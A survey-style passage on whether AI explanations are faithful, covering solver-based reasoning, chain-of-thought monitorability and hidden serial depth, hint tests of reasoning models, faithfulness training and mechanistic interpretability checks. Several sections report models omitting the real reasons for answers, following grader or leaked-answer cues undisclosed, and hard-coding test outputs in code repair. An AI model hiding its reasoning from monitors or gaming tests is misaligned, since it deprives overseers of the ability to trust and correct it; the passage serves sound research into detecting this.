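Stronger instructions gave mixed results. When Somov and colleagues told models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, the strict score on claim checking rose from 50% to 76% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell from 31% to 21% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its score on chemistry grading from 52% to 73% but did not help with claim checking.

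### Forcing the answer to come from the structure

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule $C$, and counted the tool's result as the answer. The difference between the two scores fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. The models now only had to copy the structure, and the tool had no access to the question.

Accuracy often fell as well. Across all 12 models, it fell from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 59% to 50% on claim checking and from 40% to 30% on predicting program outputs, but hardly changed on chemistry grading. Badly formed requests to the tool may account for some of the loss, especially in small models. But a model that gives the answer itself can be right even when its structure is wrong, which isn't possible when a tool computes the answer from that structure. As with concept bottlenecks, some of the original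 accuracy had depended on information that bypassed the explanation.

An overlapping team (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) tried to train models to write better structures in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Four small models wrote computational graphs, in which each node is a number or an operation on earlier nodes, and running the graph gives the answer. The models learned first from example graphs, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded valid graphs, correct results and, on arithmetic tasks, intermediate values that matched a reference graph.

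The table shows average accuracy across the four models. On the last two tasks, the whole proof had to be correct.

| Task | Trained on written reasoning | Reinforcement learning, free-form reasoning | Reinforcement learning, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+: school maths with redefined operations | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM: artificial maths problems | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH: competition problems | 40% | 61% | 19% |
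| Entailment: science proofs | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| ProofWriter: logical proofs | 48% | 10% | 61% |

Graphs did best on four tasks but were far behind on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some MATH solutions written in ordinary language. Many competition problems may also be hard to express as a short chain of arithmetic.

The example graphs for arithmetic had to end in an operation, to exclude graphs that only state the answer, such as `answer = 7`. But a graph could still compute 7 × 1.

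For a separate test, the models also stated an answer after writing the graph. In GSM8K+, the prompt redefines the arithmetic symbols. For example, if "+" means "add and then subtract 2", then 3 + 2 is 3. One model's graphs gave the correct result 44.29% of the time, but its stated answers were correct only 0.20% of the time and matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the old answers. Some memorisation is likely, since their tests found signs of the original problems in the training data. But a model that read its own graph and used ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers, so we can't tell from the 42.0% whether the model remembered them or worked them out. Either way, the graph correctly explained only the result of running it, not the answer the model stated.

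A model's graphs and stated answers can be about equally accurate and still disagree. On MATH, the same model's graphs were right 29.37% of the time and its stated answers 29.82%, but the two matched on only 69% of problems. After an edit to the graph, the strict score was 38%. Training had raised the average strict score on MATH from 21% to 40%, but a solver that runs the graph follows every edit.

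### When the program is all a user needs

Someone who wants to know how many eggs Claire eats can check the answer without knowing why the model wrote its program. They need to check that the numbers match the question, that the steps make sense, and that the solver's result is the one they received. If all three hold, the answer is right, even if the model had guessed it beforehand.

Programs that take their numbers as inputs are easier to audit. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and supplied the real ones only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving in the reasoning texts without reducing accuracy. Warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter. An auditor can also run such a program on new numbers, for which a remembered answer would probably be wrong.

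The program does not fully explain the answer when the choice of method is in question. Suppose a bank has a model write one lending program, which the bank then runs on every application. The program contains the rules behind each decision, and anyone can check that they are the same for everybody. If the model instead reads each application and writes a new program for it, an applicant whose debts are 40% of income might get a program with a limit of 38%, while another with debts of 41% gets a limit of 42%. Each decision follows from its program, but the model may have chosen the limit to produce a particular decision.

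## Must a model that reasons in writing reveal its reasons?

Most language models that reason in writing have no solver to run their work. The model writes a chain of thought, reads it back along with the question, and then writes the answer itself. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model has to use this text on sufficiently hard problems, because it can't do enough of the work without writing it down. Part of the computation is then visible, but the text may still omit the reasons for the answer.

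### Why long computations need written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and attention lets each one use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. A high layer's result can reach a low layer only through a token the model writes, which enters the first layer when the model computes the next token. A computation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text.

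*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems and tests it on a puzzle. The model gets an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and has to name which of 60 orientations the object ends in. The order of the rotations matters. If the list is long enough, a model that can't write down intermediate results does no better than guessing, regardless of its training.

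Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). The text therefore did more than give the model extra time, since filler also does that but only lets the model do more work in parallel, not more steps in sequence.

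A model can follow more than one step per layer, however. Models that wrote nothing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They may have combined the rotations in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 rotations. The theorem guarantees that for any given model, some list is too long to follow without writing, but it doesn't show that a model with dozens of layers has to write down a calculation of 100 steps.

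A model can also fail without its written reasoning because it never learned to work without it. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of puzzles with four rotations when it had its full reasoning, but none of the Qwen3 models got above 3% without it. They did just as badly on two easier versions of the puzzle that a model could in principle solve without writing anything, so the drop shows that these models relied on their written reasoning, but not that they had to.

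On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the written reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. The necessity argument doesn't apply to the problems they solved with filler, so any reasoning they write for those problems may play no part in producing the answer.

### How much can happen out of sight?

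*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential work a model can do between one readable point and the next. The paper counts basic operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest path between those points. Its upper bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model examined and 11,662 for the largest. A single step of reasoning may take many such operations, so these figures don't mean the models can take thousands of hidden reasoning steps.

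To use this measure, someone first has to decide which points are readable, and that decision can change the result greatly. DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a whole block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can.

Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a fixed rule that counts an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human text and nobody has since expanded what it can contain or changed how the model interprets it. This lets researchers calculate the depth before training begins. But ordinary reinforcement learning can't change the result, so the measure would miss a model that gradually gave common words private meanings.

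### What the argument leaves out

Suppose a model assessing a loan application adds up a long list of monthly debt payments in writing. It finds that they come to 39% of the applicant's income, just under the bank's limit of 40%, and refuses the loan, saying this is too close to the limit. The model may well have needed the text to add up the payments. But perhaps it refused because of the applicant's neighbourhood, which it could read off the form in one step. The necessity argument applies only to the addition, so the model could have left its real reason out of the text. Many of the reasons people most want to know about also take very little computation.

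The neighbourhood could affect the decision in two ways. The form is still part of the model's input when it writes its decision, so the information could go straight from the prompt to the answer. It could also affect the text, by leading the model to stress the 39% where it would have excused the same figure for someone else. The decision would then follow from the text, but the text would not explain why the model argued that way, just as a select-then-predict model does not explain its choice of words.

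The words could also mean something other than what a reader assumes. The theorems that He and colleagues prove don't require readable text. A model that swapped the names of two orientations throughout its working could follow the rotations just as well. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words in roughly the usual way because the models learned language from human writing, though they warn that further training could weaken this tendency. They also acknowledge that a model might write only harmless-looking reasoning on a hard task and keep the rest hidden.

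### Sufficient, complete and necessary

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties that a faithful reasoning text should have. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the text and $A$ the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** the text largely settles the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** once we know the text, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
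- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

"Necessity" here means that the model needed the text to reach a particular answer, while the argument from Korbak and colleagues is about whether a model could do the task at all without writing. In the loan example, the text about the 39% could be both sufficient and necessary, but it would still be incomplete if changing only the neighbourhood on the form, with the text held fixed, reversed the decision.

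To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token. If $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the total sizes of the gradients over the tokens of the prompt, the text and the answer, the prompt's share is

$$\frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

and a high share suggests a shortcut from prompt to answer. The corresponding share for the text measures necessity.

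They checked their measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency ranked the two models in the same order as the judges did. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's predictions with the text visible and hidden when it answers, ranked them in the opposite order. This is a weak test, because a meaningless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

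Some of their other measures block attention from the answer to the prompt, but the answer can still depend on more than the written words. When the model produces the answer, it still attends to its internal vectors at each position in the written reasoning, and it computed those vectors while attending to the prompt. The vectors could therefore carry information about the neighbourhood even if no word mentions it. Ruling this out would require a separate run in which the model receives only the written words.

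### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out reasons by supplying one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern. When the pattern led to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

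Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. They switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
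| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least open about social pressure, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a model is just agreeing with them.

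These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and used AI judges only on texts that had none. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The models apparently tended to mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason.

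The figures for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues tested the model, as did Young. Chua and Evans tested it with hints in prompts, and Cornish and Rogers tested it on logic puzzles.

| Source | Test | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Hints in prompts | 59% |
| Young | More explicit hints, Claude as judge | 74.8% |
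| Young | More explicit hints, phrase search first | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | under 2% |

Young suggests that the result differs from the 39% because the wording was more explicit, the model had been updated and the standard for acknowledgment was looser. A user therefore can't judge from a single percentage how open DeepSeek-R1 is about its reasons in general.

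People who see only the final response learn even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that researchers overstate the problem by testing models on tasks easy enough to do without reasoning in writing. This fairly defends the necessity argument, which doesn't cover such tasks. It is less reassuring about prejudice or flattery, which can take just as little reasoning even when the rest of the task is hard.

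Some evidence from inside a model supports the distinction between easy and hard cases. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen 3-4B's reasoning as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. The model's internal signal for safety shifted for several steps afterwards in hard cases, while in easy cases the effect was small and soon faded. But the researchers defined hard cases as those where flawed steps made the model's decisions worse, so some difference was to be expected.

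### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text doesn't qualify as an explanation without further checks. They say each step should matter to the answer, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. The last requirement is doubtful, as they partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would fail it.

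They give examples that would not show up in hint tests alone. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later without mentioning the change, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text. In another example, researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote what looked like a derivation, but an analysis of its internals indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

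Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving something out is different from saying something false. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. They then ran several tests on these cases.

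One test replaced all of the model's written reasoning with three dots. If this changes the answer, the reasoning must have mattered. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. So some of the written reasoning that omitted the hint affected the answer, though in most settings the majority apparently did not.

They also sampled 128 responses per question, to see whether a model that omits the hint once might mention it another time. If $n$ of these responses switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses mentions it is

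$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It barely rose with two less conversational hints: an answer in the question's metadata and black squares beside the suggested option.

Occasional, random honesty would produce the rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that it would not and take the rise as a sign that the texts are incomplete. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A rate close to zero would likewise produce a nearly flat line, as with the other two hints. An applicant who receives one explanation isn't helped if one of the other 15 would have contained the real reason.

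Their best evidence separates the two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $p(P, C)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $P$ and text $C$, and let $P'$ and $C'$ be the prompt with the hint and the text that the model writes in response to it. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(P', C) - p(P, C), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(P, C') - p(P, C)$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises the probability to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 percentage points. Keeping the old prompt but using the new text raises it from 10% to 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 percentage points.

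With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. For Qwen3-32B, the new text made the metadata's answer less likely, so the hint presumably influenced the answer by another route.

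These results refute the idea that the text is always just a justification added after the decision, but they don't show that the text gives the model's reason. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for option B. Anyone who reads that argument, including the model, will be more inclined to choose B, so the indirect effect will be large. But the argument won't reveal that the model would have defended option C if the professor had preferred C.

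The AI judge in these experiments was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "unfaithful". Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, but their critics don't. Neither side claims that a reader would learn about the hint from a text that omits it. An omission can be as serious as a false statement when a bank must give its principal reasons for refusing a loan.

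Both sides also recommend checking reasoning text by other means. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that information from inside the model helps. They trained a classifier on Qwen3's internal states to recognise reasoning that others had labelled unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 75% over five datasets, compared with about 57% for an AI judge and 50% for guessing.

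### Does training strengthen the guarantee?

Rewarding models only for correct answers doesn't reliably make them more open about their reasons. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that when such training taught a model to exploit hints, the model disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a model for writing text that helps others predict its behaviour:

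1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as the professor's opinion.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. The model trains on the successful texts and learns to avoid the misleading ones.

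The model may go on deferring to professors, as long as it admits it. To measure success, they combine the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

$$\sqrt{\text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}}$$

A model that always blamed the professor would score 0, because the simulator would never clear it.

Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points in models with up to 235 billion parameters, much larger than those in most of the other experiments. When the test used varied questions on related topics, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The gains also didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it. This suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence more than they learned a general habit of giving reasons.

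The rewritten texts are also not records of how the model reached those answers, because it wrote them after answering. Training on them may teach the model to notice a cue's influence while reasoning, or only to recognise when it should mention one. Predictions would improve in either case.

Jia and colleagues try to change the route that information takes. During training, they discourage the model from learning shortcuts between prompt and answer. In their most consistently successful version, called CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the weights. They compared this with standard reinforcement learning on three tasks:

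- **Arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time.** Standard training taught a small Gemma model to follow the hints, usually without mentioning them. CoT Gradient led the model to mention them much more often and to get more answers right when the hint was wrong.
- **Repairing code.** The model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. It learned this trick under every method. After standard training it almost never described the trick in its reasoning, but after CoT Gradient it often did.
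- **Mathematics without hints in training.** When the researchers added wrong hints afterwards, models from both methods followed them about equally often. With CoT Gradient, the hint showed up in about 90% of the reasoning texts that followed it, while the rate under standard training fell as training went on.

The third result is the most encouraging, because the model had not been trained on hints. It is still evidence rather than a guarantee, because the restrictions apply only during training. When someone uses the trained model, the answer can again depend directly on the prompt, and nothing prevents a shortcut that the tests didn't cover.

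A stricter design could give the written reasoning, without the original prompt, to a fresh copy of the model and use that copy's answer. The answer would then depend on the applicant only through the written reasoning. But the first copy would still have seen the neighbourhood on the form, and could have written harsher reasoning because of it.

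## How can the gap between a stand-in and the original be measured?

The easiest check is to compare outputs, but a stand-in can pass it perfectly and still get the steps wrong. Suppose a small network takes three bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. It computes $a$ XOR $b$ first and then combines the result with $c$. A researcher proposes a stand-in that computes $b$ XOR $c$ first. With $\oplus$ for XOR, the two are

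$$\text{original: } v = a \oplus b,\ \ y = v \oplus c \qquad\qquad \text{stand-in: } w = b \oplus c,\ \ y = a \oplus w$$

The order of the XORs doesn't change the result, so the stand-in and the network give the same output on all eight possible inputs. The stand-in therefore gets a perfect score on this check, even though it is wrong about what the network computes first.

Most models have too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers compare the stand-in's outputs with the original's on a sample. The result, like surrogate fidelity, is an average over that sample. A more demanding check uses inputs of a different kind from those used to build the stand-in. The simplified bracket-matching models that Friedman and colleagues studied would have passed the first check but failed this one.

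Anyone who tests inputs one at a time can still miss the one that matters. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover whole regions of inputs at once. Their stand-in is a circuit $C$, which keeps some parts of the network $G$ and freezes the rest at fixed values. They require that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a set distance of some chosen examples. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then either rules out any input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$, or fails to do so. They also have a version in which the frozen parts may take any values they could have on inputs in the region, so that a circuit can't pass because of one lucky choice.

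Hadad and colleagues report that, on image classifiers, even tiny changes could make circuits that standard methods had found by sampling stop agreeing with the original model. Their own guarantees hold only near the chosen examples. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove similar statements about attention in transformers, such as that the most-attended tokens stay the same under a bounded set of changes.

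### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention can expose the mistake in the parity example. The researcher runs the model on one input, called the source, and records an intermediate value. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace the intermediate value with the recorded one. They do the same with the stand-in and compare the outputs. Here the source is (1,0,0) and the base is (0,0,0):

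| | Value copied from (1,0,0) | Output on (0,0,0) with the copied value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $a \oplus b$ | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |
| Stand-in, $b \oplus c$ | 0 | 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 |

This one result refutes the stand-in, but another source might not have. With (0,1,0) as the source, both intermediate values are 1 and both outputs are 1. The original and the stand-in agree on 32 of the 64 possible pairs of base and source. The share of pairs on which they agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, even though their ordinary outputs always match.

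Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a formal theory around such tests in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. In the strictest version, each variable has its own separate group of neurons.

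Large networks rarely keep variables separate in this way. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues therefore train a rotation of a layer's vector so that a few of the rotated coordinates behave like the variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs and rotate the vector back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to the language model Alpaca. Nobody can test every pair of inputs on a model of this size, so the accuracy is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistics for such estimates that remain valid whenever the researcher stops testing.

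Interchange interventions can also reveal a misleading name. In the earlier example of leakage, giving the northern applicant the southern applicant's "stable income" score would turn a refusal into an approval, which would not happen if the score carried only what its name describes.

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing whether an explanation leaves out something important. It replaces a model's internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

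Jacobian matching, discussed earlier with transcoders, also compares how the stand-in and the original respond to changes, but only very small ones. An interchange intervention makes a larger change by inserting a value that the model produced on another input. That value may still never occur naturally in combination with the rest of the run.

### Trying the checks on known cases

A check is useful only if bad explanations fail it. To find out, researchers apply it where they already know the right verdict.

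*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting near the output. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change a great deal. The maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the later layers became random. They mostly showed edges in the picture, though they had looked convincing.

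Researchers can also start with a program and build a network that runs it. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. The program is then the correct explanation of the network, and an interpretability method should be able to recover it. Trained networks are much messier than compiled ones, so success on a compiled network is only weak evidence that a method works on trained ones, but failure counts more strongly against it. The Sparse Transformer described earlier is a compromise because it learns from data but its true units are known.

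A control of this kind weakened the evidence for one published explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for this kind of network, and one had supported its account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. They conclude that, in this setting, interventions might give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for one.

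### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to grade explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A good explanation of a model should allow a much shorter proof than running it on all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million), which proves its accuracy exactly but requires no understanding.

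Each model has one attention head and no MLPs. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and it copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues turn this account into a proof as follows:

1. Attention produces a weighted average, so the result for a varied sequence lies between the results for simpler ones. If the model is right on all the related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the varied sequence too. This leaves on the order of $64^3$ cases, about 262,000.
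2. For anything the explanation leaves out, such as the small effect of word order, assume whatever would hurt the model most.
3. Count the inputs on which the model would still be right. Their share is a lower bound on its true accuracy.

A wrong explanation produces a low bound but can't produce a false one, because the proof has to allow for every difference between the explanation and the model. The table shows averages over the 151 models, with more aggressive simplifications further down.

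| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts of the calculation separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs roughly four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs that need less computation rely on more of the explanation, so their bounds are looser where the explanation is only approximately true. For example, some assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that came closer to meeting this assumption. However, the last two rows show a weakness of the method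 as a measure of faithfulness. Better algebra doubles the bound, even though the models and most of the account of how they work stay the same.

Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare explanations of their networks. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far its logits could be from the original's. If the correct answer leads by at least 5 in the idealised network, and the differences between the two networks could reduce that lead by at most 3, the original must also give the correct answer. This method measures the substitution gap directly and shows whether it is large enough to change the answer.

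Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half the networks the proven minimum was 0%, and many of these departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The rival explanation they tested gave a minimum of 0% every time, but that doesn't prove it false. They accept that it contains real observations, and that they may have made harsher assumptions than necessary in turning it into a proof.

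### Why proofs have stayed small

Worst-case errors grow quickly when a calculation has several steps. Gross and colleagues could safely simplify the combined matrix that determines attention. When they simplified the matrices that make it up one by one, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound was useless. For a deep network, if layer $l$ can magnify an error by at most $K_l$ and adds a new error of at most $\tau_l$, then

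$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

With $K_l = 3$ at every layer and no new errors, an initial error of 0.01 could reach 590 after ten layers. Real errors probably don't grow this much at every layer, but a proof has to cover that case unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen.

The models in the first study had no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to an MLP that adds numbers on a clock face, giving both an explanation and a formal proof. Someone still had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that a single set of features describes many layers at once.

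That proof works in principle and gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the error terms for a full model are too large to give one. Much of the error comes from features that act together on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered. After training that discouraged such interactions, the figure was 63%.

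*BlockCert* (2025) comes closer to a practical language model by replacing each block of a transformer with a simplified version and recording the error. A computer-checked theorem combines these errors into a bound for the whole model. Although the logic that combines the errors is certain, the numbers used for TinyLlama were measured on examples, so the resulting bound is only as general as those examples.

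### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

More than one explanation might pass every check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to search almost exhaustively for explanations.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables might be. They found 159 placements with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

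Hadad and colleagues give a simple example of how different circuits can produce the same output. A network XORs six values, including $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the result always equals $x_2$. A circuit that keeps only $x_2$ reproduces the output, and so does one that keeps only $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Neither contains an unnecessary part, so looking for redundant parts won't settle which one to prefer.

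Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer parts of the network were spare. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

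These counts probably overstate the number of truly rival explanations. When a value passes unchanged through two layers, one explanation can place it in the first layer and another in the second, and Méloux and colleagues would count these as different. The circuit search also tested only outputs, and the parity example shows that this is a weak check. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Still, the networks were tiny, and nobody can run the same search on a language model.

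Méloux and colleagues discuss whether people need to choose between competing explanations of a network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same result for every intervention that people will make, choosing between them may be unnecessary. But people usually want an explanation partly for situations they haven't foreseen, where the two could disagree. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for all of the network's internal states, including those an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

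A researcher may be able to compare a stand-in with the original without identifying the mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding that interpretation, and demonstrates the algorithm on toy and pretrained language models.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

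Interchange interventions also depend on the mapping that locates each variable in the network. If the mapping can be complicated enough, the false stand-in for the parity network passes every test.

Suppose the network's middle layer holds $v = a \oplus b$, $c$ and a spare copy of $a$ that the network never uses. These three values determine $w = b \oplus c$, since $w = v \oplus a \oplus c$. A mapping can therefore describe the layer as containing $w$, $a$ and $c$. To change $w$ to a new value $w'$, the mapping works backwards and writes $v = w' \oplus a \oplus c$ into the network. The network then outputs

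$$v \oplus c = w' \oplus a$$

which is exactly the stand-in's prediction. The score rises from 50% to 100% on the 64 pairs, although the network itself never computes $b \oplus c$. The mapping computes it, with the help of a value that the network ignores.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

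- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input. Without the spare copy of $a$, the parity network would fail this condition, because (0,0,0) and (1,1,0) would look the same.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

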